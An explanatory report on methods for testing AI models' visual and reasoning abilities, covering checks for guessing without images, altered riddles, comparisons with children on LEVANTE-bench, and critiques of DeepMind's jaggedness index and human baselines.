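To find out whether a model can guess the answers to a visual test, researchers remove the images. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six widely used tests. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They tended to describe the missing images in confident detail, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a model used the image. In a separate experiment, a small text-only model trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test beat radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from that test.

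The result depends on how researchers run the check. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, the model did worse in most categories than when they didn't mention the missing image. The usual instruction to guess can therefore make a test look sounder than it is.

A single run has the opposite problem, because it counts lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models got right without images, which eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions on three tests. On a test with five options per question, random guessing by three models would eliminate about half the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) repeats the check to address this. Without images, a model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times.

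Some tests also contain patterns that a model could learn and use to guess answers without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a text-only model on part of a test and seeing how well it guesses the rest. This training raised a small model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates. It made little difference on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of that test's multiple-choice questions without images. The way VSI-Bench's questions are written therefore helps models guess the answers, while general knowledge probably explains more of the guessing on MMMU.

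The picture can also give away the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, includes a check that removes the question and leaves the picture and any answer options. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) shows this problem in an existing test of whether models notice unanswerable questions. The test's developers had masked parts of some images, and the masking alone identified every unanswerable item.

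### Familiar wording

A model may recognise a famous problem and give its usual answer even when someone has changed the problem, as GPT-3.5 did with Ullman's transparent bag. Fascendini and colleagues altered their 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after he arrived.

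| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models have almost the same overall average, although they failed on opposite halves of the test. Models were also more likely to get an altered riddle wrong if they had memorised the original. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the gap might be smaller in models that do.

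A model might instead mistake the altered detail for a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this by telling models that each problem was correct as written. Scores rose somewhat on the altered problems but generally fell on the originals.

Retelling a simplified puzzle as a different story can help show why a model fails it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took a puzzle about chameleons that change colour in pairs, changed one number to make it trivial, then retold the trivial version as a story about football fans. They did the same with 63 other puzzles. Every model did better on the retold versions than on the trivial versions that resembled the originals. The models could therefore do at least some of the reasoning, and the familiar wording had caused errors.

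### Reading the four outcomes

Each pair of matched versions has one of four outcomes.

| Original | Altered | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model responds to the detail that changes the answer | Whether it still passes without the image, and on more pairs |
| Pass | Fail | It relied on memory or familiar wording, or the change made the item harder | How people do on the altered item, and how the model does on a retold version |
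| Fail | Pass | It favours the answer that happens to fit the altered item, or the original needs something extra, such as spotting a trick | Whether its wrong answers are all alike |
| Fail | Fail | It lacks the ability, or something that both versions require is in the way | Simpler questions about the same material, and another answer format |

One pair proves little, because a model guessing between two options will pass both versions a quarter of the time. Over 100 pairs, it would pass both versions in about 25, one version in about 50, and neither in about 25, for an average score of 50%. A model that always gives the same answer would also average 50%, but it would never pass both versions of a pair, because their correct answers differ.

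*New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) found almost exactly this second pattern. Vision-language models were given evidence about a physical system and had to choose the next experiment or stop. The best model chose correctly 49.5% of the time, but no model chose correctly for both images in more than 0.3% of the image pairs. The models mostly repeated the same choice whatever the image showed.

### When the test hides the ability

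Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed in 2023 that asking a language model about a sentence can hide knowledge that is evident in the probabilities the model assigns to text. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether demanding tests hide more of what less capable models can do. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

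| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities the model gives to listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Not significantly |
| Predicting the next word | Answer a question about what comes next | Read off the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
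| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The less demanding method generally gave better results. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding methods revealed both abilities earlier.

Guessing could explain part of the result for analogies. A model that can't solve analogies will sometimes pick the right answer from a list by chance but will hardly ever write it, so the weakest models would show the largest gap even if having to write the answer didn't hide any ability. The grammar and word-prediction comparisons don't have this problem, although the statistical evidence on grammar is weak. The study is good evidence that the way of asking can hide an ability in a small model, but it doesn't show how large the effect is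 in current commercial models.

Newer studies have found several things that can lower a larger model's score.

**Answer format.** *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) compared accuracy on 981 questions, which fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Answers were correct in both formats for 804 questions, only with five options for 115, only with ten for 11, and in neither format for 51. For 102 of the 115 questions missed only with ten options, the wrong choice was one of the added options. The order of the options also changed, so their number may not be the only cause of the drop. Multiple choice can also inflate scores. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B got 100% on one multiple-choice task without seeing any images, apparently by using the positions of the answers.

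**Image quality.** Firestone notes that some of the tiny changes that fool image-recognition networks are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so people couldn't have seen them. Similarly, a model can't see details that are lost when software shrinks a picture before the model receives it. The assessor should enlarge the relevant part and ask again, and should also check that the model can tell what the picture shows, as the block-tower study did by asking about colours.

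In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain complexity. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the models may have reached their output limit. Malek and colleagues accept that the design had flaws, but they found that accuracy fell as their own tasks got longer. Answers cut off by a length limit should be counted separately from wrong answers. More reasoning doesn't always help much, either. In *New Evidence, Same Choice*, brief reasoning raised the best score on image pairs to only 5.9%.

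**Prompting.** *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 flawed engineering problems about beams and disks. The model rejected 97.5% of them when the prompt stated the relevant limit, and 47.5% when the prompt contained a different note. The lower score is a false failure if the test is meant to show whether the model can apply the limit. It is not if the test is meant to show whether the model would think of the limit, because stating it gives away the answer.

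**Wrong answer keys.** Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer questions from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, only 69.7% of their answers matched the official ones, and on one test only 45% did, which is below chance. A model that answers as most people do would be marked wrong on many of those items.

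### Testing the model or the system

A test of the unaided model measures only the network's abilities, while a test of the deployed system also covers its instructions, software tools and any checks on its answers. The two tests can give opposite results and both be correct. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for reading heart scans that compares each answer with the one its models would give without the image. The system never described a missing image, although the individual models in it sometimes did.

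The rule for counting with code therefore applies to other tools, and a test of the deployed system should allow exactly the tools that users will have. Preparing the input can also help the system. In 2024 a pre-release version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, the harder test on which ConceptARC is based, but it received the grids as numbers. That score doesn't apply to a product that has to read the grids from a photograph.

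### Can any failure count as real?

If researchers can always blame a failure on the test, they can never show that a model lacks an ability. For example, *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* concludes that it is still unclear whether image-recognition networks really see differently from people or whether the comparisons have been unfair.

Firestone answers that some deficits remain even when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't produce English sounds, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, so the shape of his throat is a poor explanation for his failure. Firestone's AI example is a study that trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.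 The task was simple, people and networks had the same two possible answers, and blurred vision could not explain the result.

That study's researchers went further and said that networks without feedback connections were fundamentally unable to learn such relations well. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning. Those nine networks did fail, but their failure was a poor basis for a claim about every network without feedback connections.

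An excuse for a failure is useful only if it makes a prediction. If the answer format is to blame, for example, a different format should raise the score. The assessor should therefore list the plausible excuses before the test, along with the result that would count as a deficit. For tracking hidden objects, the rule might be as follows (the figures are illustrative):

1. Adults get at least 90% of the matched pairs right.
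2. The model gets at least 95% of control pairs right. These have the same length, question and answer format, but the impossible event happens in full view.
3. The model gets fewer than half of the pairs with hidden objects right.
4. Its score stays below half with a second answer format, sharper video and a higher limit on reasoning.

If all four hold, the profile should record a deficit for that version of the model under those conditions. Anyone who still blames the test should name a change nobody has tried, and try it. If one of the changes brings the model up to the adults' level, the original result was a false failure. Any result in between doesn't settle whether the failure reflects a deficit.

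Rules set in advance can also turn out to be wrong. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one kind of answer to each riddle, then found that some riddles had other valid solutions. They reported the results under both scoring rules, and the main finding held both times.

### Checklist

- Write down the claim, whether it concerns the model or the system, and what would count as a deficit.
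- Use new or private items, and check whether the model can recite any published ones.
- Remove the image without telling the model, and repeat the run several times.
- Score matched pairs and report all four outcomes.
- Retell any altered item that the model fails in an unfamiliar setting.
- Have people answer the same items, and correct the answer key if necessary.
- Before recording a failure, try another answer format, a clearer image, more room to reason and a different prompt.
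- Read a sample of the answers, including the correct ones.

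## Scoring models against people and building the profile

Once a result has passed these checks, an assessor still needs to know how people do on the same items. Comparing a model's scores with children's can show whether the same items are hard for both. Adults' scores can put results from very different tests on a common scale, so a profile can show them side by side.

### A children's test for models

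*LEVANTE-bench*, from June 2026, compares 22 vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, who gave 309,108 responses. The 1,020 children in Colombia took the tests at school, the 339 in Germany at home and the 188 in Canada in a laboratory. The tests come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project that shares free measures of child development. Researchers at Stanford chose six of its multiple-choice tasks that were suitable for models.

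| Task | What the test-taker does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | 25% |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about the beliefs and emotions of people in a story | 25% to 50% |
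| Matrix reasoning | Picks the missing piece of a 3 × 3 pattern | 25% |
| Mental rotation | Picks the rotated copy of a shape over its mirror image | 50% |

LEVANTE warns that score differences between the three sites can't be interpreted, because the sites recruited and tested children differently. For the same reason, a model's scores can't support a claim that it beats German children but trails Canadian ones.

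### Putting children of different ages on one scale

Questions that suit a five-year-old bore a twelve-year-old, so LEVANTE's software picks questions that roughly match each child's estimated ability. This keeps the tests short, but it makes the percentage of correct answers almost useless for comparing children, because more able children get harder questions.

Item response theory solves this problem by estimating each child's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

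P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the item is one unit easier, the chance rises to 73%, and if it is one unit harder, it falls to 27%. LEVANTE's scoring also allows for guessing. With four options, a child whose ability equals the difficulty would be right 62.5% of the time. For mental rotation, the scoring also estimates how sharply each item separates stronger children from weaker ones.

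Suppose a test has five items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 (invented numbers, ignoring guessing), and one child has an ability of −1 and another has an ability of 1. If the software gives each child only items at their own level, both get half of them right. If both took all five items, the formula predicts 33% for the first child and 67% for the second. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) uses this kind of reconstruction on the vocabulary scores of 145 English-speaking children before comparing them with models. Averaging the raw LEVANTE answers at each age, without this step, will give the wrong baseline.

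As *Position* (2025) explains, an ability score is a quantity defined by the formula, not a rescaled percentage, so it is only as good as the formula's description of how test-takers answer. The Rasch model gives each test-taker one ability and assumes that items follow the same order of difficulty for everyone. More general versions suit an uneven system better because they allow several abilities and let each item draw on them in different proportions.

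The meaning of a model's score also depends on whose answers were used to estimate the difficulty of the questions. If children's answers were used, the score places the model among children, provided the model fits the scale at all. A scale estimated from models' answers, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, ranks models against one another and has no link to any age.

### Comparing tasks, items and errors

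The Stanford researchers gave each model every item at least ten times in English, shuffling the options between runs. They compared the models with children in three ways.

They first compared whole tasks, using the Rasch scores to estimate how children would do on every item, averaging the results for each task, and correlating the six averages with each model's. Larger and more accurate models matched the children's pattern of task difficulty more closely. Even the commercial models matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other, mainly because the models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on mental rotation. With only six tasks, one or two unusual scores can change the correlation a lot.

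Within each task, the researchers checked whether the items that children found easy were also easy for the model. The correlations were mostly positive but small. The correlation for mathematics couldn't be calculated for GPT 5.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because both models got every item in the comparison right.

Finally, they compared wrong answers. If 30% of children miss a question by confusing "over" with "under", a model that resembles children should make the same mistake. The researchers measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how badly the model's spread of answers would serve as a prediction of the children's. It is zero when the two spreads are identical, and it grows when children often choose answers that the model rarely gives. If *d* is the share of children who choose an option and *m* is the share of the model's runs that do, the divergence is the sum,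 over all the options, of

d × ln(d / m)

The researchers first grouped the children by ability, since only more able children see the hardest items. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' errors were most like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' errors were most like those of more able children. Vocabulary and matrix reasoning showed no such general pattern.

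A low divergence does not mean that a model is good, or even that it thinks like a child. Suppose 70% of children choose the right answer and 10% choose each of the three wrong ones (invented figures). The researchers add a tiny number, 10⁻¹², to each share to avoid dividing by zero, which gives these results:

| Model's answers | Divergence from the children |
|---|---|
| Same spread as the children | 0 |
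| Even guessing among the four options | 0.45 |
| Always right | 7.3 |

The model that guesses looks far more childlike than the model that is always right. This may explain why the divergence for mental rotation was low for every model, and it could also account for some of the resemblance between small models and less able children. Ten runs is also a small sample for this measure, because a model that picks a particular wrong answer 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never picking it in ten runs. The divergence then jumps as if the model could never make that mistake.

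### What the models found easy and hard

The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, and badly on matrix reasoning and mental rotation. All scored roughly at chance on mental rotation. Accuracy generally rose with model size.

Children and models also differed in what they found hard within each task. In mathematics, children had most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble counting arrays of objects. Children were also relatively better than models at addition and at finding a missing number. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. The models showed the reverse, although differences between near-chance scores deserve little weight. In theory of mind, children found some kinds of question harder than others, whereas the models did about equally well on questions about reality, emotions and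 false beliefs.

These patterns are averages over 22 models, 19 of which are open and some of which are very small. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had perfect scores on the mathematics items in the comparison, so counting can't have been a serious weakness for either of them on this test. A profile of either model should use its own results instead of the average.

### Limits of the comparison

Before the main experiment, the researchers tried many prompts on small open models and found large, inconsistent effects. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 48.2% and 84.1% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Telling the model it was an expert and using a clearer layout raised one InternVL model's matrix reasoning score by 12.7 points, but an expert prompt lowered a smaller InternVL model's score by 20.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often hurt the smallest models,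 which reached their output limit before answering. The researchers chose one short prompt that avoided very bad results for any model. Using the same prompt for every model is fair for ranking them, but it may understate what a particular model can do.

No prompt reliably beat chance on mental rotation after the researchers controlled for models' preference for certain answer positions. The highest score, 62.7%, was not a statistically significant improvement on chance. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning did no better. Poor prompting is therefore unlikely to explain why small models fail at this task.

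Two other settings could have hidden some ability in the larger models. The researchers resized every image to 512 × 512 pixels, which could blur a crowded array but probably not a single shape. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens for open models and 2,048 for commercial ones. If the cap includes hidden reasoning, it could cut off a model that reasons at length. In Jia and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used more than 2,048 tokens to count 150 dots. An assessor who repeats the test should raise both the image resolution and the token cap.

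The commercial models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The study included no Claude model and none of the systems that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Late-2026 models may no longer guess at mental rotation, since GPT-6 Astra matched people on a different test of two-dimensional spatial reasoning. A new run could overstate the newer models' abilities, because LEVANTE's items are public on GitHub and may be in their training data.

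### Why "the level of a six-year-old" misleads

An age equivalent is the age at which the average child gets a given score. Anyone can calculate one for a model, but it makes sense only if the items that are hard for children are also hard for the model. Otherwise the age depends on which items are in the test.

Suppose that six-year-olds get 90% of counting items and 25% of fraction items right, ten-year-olds get 100% and 70%, and a model gets 40% and 90%. These figures are invented, though the pattern resembles the average one in *LEVANTE-bench*. Here are the overall scores on three versions of a 20-item test:

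| Test | Six-year-olds | Ten-year-olds | Model | The model's apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 counting items, 4 fraction items | 77% | 94% | 50% | Under six |
| 10 of each | 57.5% | 85% | 65% | Between six and ten |
| 4 counting items, 16 fraction items | 38% | 76% | 80% | Over ten |

Every row describes the same model. Whichever age the assessor reports, a reader who pictures a child of that age will greatly overestimate how well the model counts and may underestimate its grasp of fractions.

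Assessors can use the Rasch formula to check whether a single ability score describes an AI model. Suppose the model gets 40% of the counting items right and 90% of the fraction items, and the items have difficulties of −2 and 1 respectively. Ignoring guessing, the counting result implies an ability of −2.4 and the fraction result implies 3.2. If the Rasch model fits, a child's two estimates should agree within chance error. The AI model's estimates are nearly six units apart, so neither a single ability score nor an age describes it, and the assessor should report the two kinds of item separately.

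An honest comparison between a model and children of a given age would name the items and the children, as in "on LEVANTE's array-counting items, the model scored about the same as the average six-year-old".

### From scores to a profile

Raw scores are hard to compare across tests. A score of 60% on mental rotation is barely better than guessing, while 60% on a hard mathematics paper may be outstanding. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (January 2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measure each score by its distance from people's scores.

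The assessor first chooses the abilities. Morris and colleagues discuss lists based on human cognition, on practical skills and on the tasks people use AI for. Lists based on cognition usually have ten to twenty main categories, few enough to read at a glance, whereas one catalogue of job skills has about 14,000 entries. The assessor then chooses a human baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a group of experts, and calculates a z-score for each task:

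z = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, so a z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues change any z above 3 to 3 and any z below −3 to −3. Without this limit, one vastly superhuman score could dominate the profile. They admit the limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using a measure based on medians instead.

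The jaggedness index summarises the profile in one number. It is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that does equally badly on every task has a perfectly smooth profile. The highest possible value is 3. Morris and colleagues also connect the profile with definitions of general intelligence and with safety, which later sections cover.

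### DeepMind's worked example

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. The AIME is a 15-question American mathematics contest on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle test called ARC above, the researchers use a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the calculation goes as follows:

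1. Its AIME score was 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.
2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was 41%, so z = (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02.
3. The average of the two is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 away from it, so the index is 1.50.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

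Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests but improved far more on the puzzles, so its index is lower. Morris and colleagues use the two tests only to illustrate the index and do not endorse them. This is still the best example of how the index can go wrong, because anyone can trace the numbers to their sources.

### Whose average, and whose spread?

The two human averages come from very different people. Only students who have done well in an earlier contest can sit the AIME. The ARC-AGI-1 average comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), whose participants were online workers paid $10 to attempt five puzzles each. If the same workers had sat the AIME, their average would almost certainly have been lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would have looked more jagged.

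The standard deviation is a more serious problem. LeGris and colleagues calculated the percentage of people who solved each of 400 puzzles, and 22.8 points is the standard deviation of those percentages, so it measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. A z-score that compares a model with people should use a standard deviation that measures how much people differ in ability. The z-score of −1.02 therefore does not place Gemini 2.5 Pro in the bottom 16% of people, contrary to Morris and colleagues' calculation.

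Nobody in the study took the whole test, so the standard deviation across people can't simply be looked up. People's scores varied a lot. About 34% solved every puzzle they saw and 17% solved none, though some of that variation was luck because each person saw only five puzzles. If the standard deviation were 30 points (an illustrative figure), Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be −0.77 and its index 1.38.

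There are smaller mismatches too:

- People had three attempts at each puzzle. After two attempts they averaged 60.2%, and the model results that LeGris and colleagues quote for comparison allowed only one or two.
- Of 946 participants, 242 did not finish. Depending on how they would have done, the true average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%.
- The human average comes from a public set of puzzles, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that the organisation verifies models' scores on a semi-private set.

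Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 41% is still below every plausible estimate of the human average. But the size of the gap remains uncertain, and the index depends entirely on the sizes of such gaps.

Published charts often mix human baselines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with subject experts on science questions and with general physicians, working without a search engine, on medical cases. For household robotics and office tasks, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do these tasks. The chart draws all the rows on one axis, despite a note that readers should not compare them. Its AI score for ARC-AGI-2, the next test in the ARC series, was also out of date. The chart, published in July 2026, gave 4.9% from a 2025 source, while ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026.

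### How the choice of tasks changes the index

With two tasks, the index is just half the distance between two z-scores. Adding tasks helps only if they measure different things. Take a model with a z-score of 2 in mathematics and −1 in puzzles, and add more tests of one ability or the other (invented figures):

| Tests in the profile | z-scores | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematics test, one puzzle test | 2, −1 | 1.5 |
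| Four mathematics tests, one puzzle test | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.2 |
| One mathematics test, four puzzle tests | 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.2 |

Repeating a test makes the model look smoother, even though the model has not changed. The last two profiles also have the same index, although one shows a strong model with a single weakness and the other a weak model with a single strength. Anyone who publishes the index should also publish the profile it was calculated from.

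A task can also become too easy to be useful. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several Gemini 4 models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On DeepMind's figures, a score of 100% on that test gives a z-score of only 1.57, compared with 2.50 for full marks on the AIME. A model that got everything right on both tests would therefore have an index of 0.47 and count as slightly jagged. A model that scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and lost three and a half marks on the AIME would have an index of zero.

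A test also stops showing the differences between models once they score near its maximum. ARC Prize gives both GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%. An assessor who used only the older test would record the same puzzle-solving ability for both.

### When nearly everyone passes

Tests borrowed from child development have the same problem with human scores. Most adults and older children get nearly everything right, so their scores bunch together just below 100%, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. This makes the standard deviation very small, and dividing by it turns a modest gap between a model's score and the human average into a very large z-score. The figures below are illustrative.

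| Task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task that nearly everyone passes | 97% | 3 points | 88% | 9 points | −3.0 |
| Harder task | 70% | 10 points | 61% | 9 points | −0.9 |
| Same easy task, much weaker model | 97% | 3 points | 40% | 57 points | −3.0 (−19 before clipping) |

The first two rows show the same 9-point shortfall relative to people on two tasks, but one model with both results would have an index of 1.05. The last row shows the opposite problem, because clipping gives a model that fails most of the items the same z-score as one that gets 88% of them right.

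Easy tasks also leave little room for high scores. Possible z-scores run from −3 to +1 on the task in the first row, and from −1.78 (nothing right) to 2.50 (full marks) on the AIME. A profile that combines children's tasks with hard exams will therefore tend to show deep troughs on the children's tasks and high peaks on the exams, so some of Moravec's paradox could come from the scale itself.

The profile should show both the z-score and the gap in percentage points. A z-score measures how unusual a failure is among people, and its defenders can argue that a comparison with people ought to work this way. If almost everyone can do something, a system that fails at it 12% of the time is unusual. But users usually want to know how often the system will fail and how serious the consequences will be, and the gap in percentage points is a better guide to the first.

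GPT-5 trailed six- and seven-year-olds by 28 points on *KidVis*. If the children's standard deviation was below about 9.3 points, GPT-5's clipped z-score is −3, the same as that of a model that scored zero. The raw gap is more informative than the clipped score.

A better remedy is to change the comparison group. Four-year-olds are still learning to pass false-belief tests, so their scores will spread out enough to make a z-score meaningful. But that z-score compares the model only with four-year-olds, so scoring two standard deviations above their mean does not show that it performs at an adult level.

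Small tests make the problem worse. On a 50-item version of the easy task, a model whose true score is 88% will typically score 4.6 points too high or too low by chance. With a human standard deviation of 3 points, that is an error of 1.5 in the z-score. Random errors also spread the z-scores apart, which raises the index. If each of ten z-scores has an error of about 0.5, a perfectly smooth model will still get an index of roughly 0.5, which is close to the difference of 0.59 between the two Gemini models.

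### Percentiles as an alternative

A second Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), avoids several of these problems. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same private tests, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The people should be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, the profile gives the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

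Testing the same sample of people on every faculty would remove the mismatch between contest students and online workers, and percentiles don't assume that scores follow a bell curve. But ceiling effects would remain. Suppose 80 out of 100 people get 20 out of 20 on a test, 15 get 19, and 5 do worse. A model that makes one mistake outperforms only 5% of them, and a model with a perfect score outperforms 20%, which sounds like a poor result. Counting each tie as half a win would raise these figures to 12.5% and 60%, so a report has to state how it treats ties. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that range from easy to very hard for people, which would prevent most ties in the overall score for a faculty.

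They also suggest using item response theory to combine tasks within a faculty. It would handle items of different difficulty well, but it shares a weakness with age equivalents, which are misleading when the items that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. In that case, one ability score for "perception" could hide a large gap between reading text and counting objects.

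Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems and give no profile of a real one. They also find too few good tests of metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) likewise describes systematic measurement of jaggedness as being at an early stage.

### Setting out the results

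Until a common set of tests exists, an assessor will have to assemble a profile from separate studies. Each row should give:

- the ability in narrow terms, such as "counts up to 20 dots" instead of "number"
- the exact model, the date, the reasoning setting and any tools
- the model's score, the score from guessing, and the number of items
- who the people were, their average, and the standard deviation across people
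- the gap in percentage points, with a margin of error
- a z-score or percentile, if the people's scores are spread out enough to support one.

Every row should include the model's reasoning setting because it can change the shape of the profile. With more reasoning, o3-mini did better on false-belief tasks but worse on true-belief tasks.

Many rows will have no z-score, because studies often publish an average for people without the spread. An assessor should leave that cell blank rather than use a standard deviation from another group or test. Rows with different human baselines can share a table if it shows each baseline, but they should not go into one index. An index is most useful for comparing successive versions of a model on the same tests with the same baseline. Even then, it can fall because a test has become too easy, so the assessor should check the individual rows before concluding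 that a model has become less jagged.

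## Checking whether the gaps last and whether they limit other abilities

A capability profile describes one model at one date. To find out whether a weakness lasts, an assessor needs scores for later models on the same items and under the same conditions, and published results rarely provide both. On BabyVision, the set of simple visual puzzles from January 2026, the best score rose from 49.7% to 90.5% in six months. But the later models could run Python code, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

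### What BabyVision tests

Chen and colleagues took their list of visual skills from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, found roughly 4,000 similar ones online, and had annotators write a question and a worked solution for each suitable picture. Two experts checked every question separately. The final set has 388 questions of 22 kinds, about a third of them multiple choice. The January results were:

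| Group of puzzles | Kinds | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 8 | Find the one figure that differs | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Visual tracking | 5 | Follow a line through crossings | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 13.7% |
| Spatial perception | 5 | Count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 12.8% |
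| Pattern recognition | 4 | Continue a series of rotated shapes | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 17.0% |
| All | 22 | | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question. The evidence about children is more limited. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school population, took a version with only 20 questions. Most models did worse on it than the average three-year-old, and only Gemini 3 Pro did consistently better. It still scored about 20 points lower than six-year-olds, a difference of four questions.

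Scores for individual puzzle types are also imprecise, since each type has about 18 questions on average and one question is worth five or six percentage points. Some differences are still too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one line-following puzzle, while most other models scored close to zero. No model scored above 21.2% on counting stacked blocks, which the adults got entirely right.

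Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn a picture into something like a description before they reason about it. A description can capture a red car on a road but loses the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each route in words, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. If Chen and colleagues are right, the gap should last until developers change how models handle images, because longer reasoning can't recover a detail that the description left out.

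### The scores six months later

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a table on its product site (Kimi, 2026) comparing its Kimi K3 with four other models that accept images. The last two columns are for ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions.

| Model | BabyVision, with Python | PerceptionBench | ZeroBench | ZeroBench, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 57.2% | 23% | 46% |
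| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 59.7% | 17% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 58.5% | 23% | 41% |
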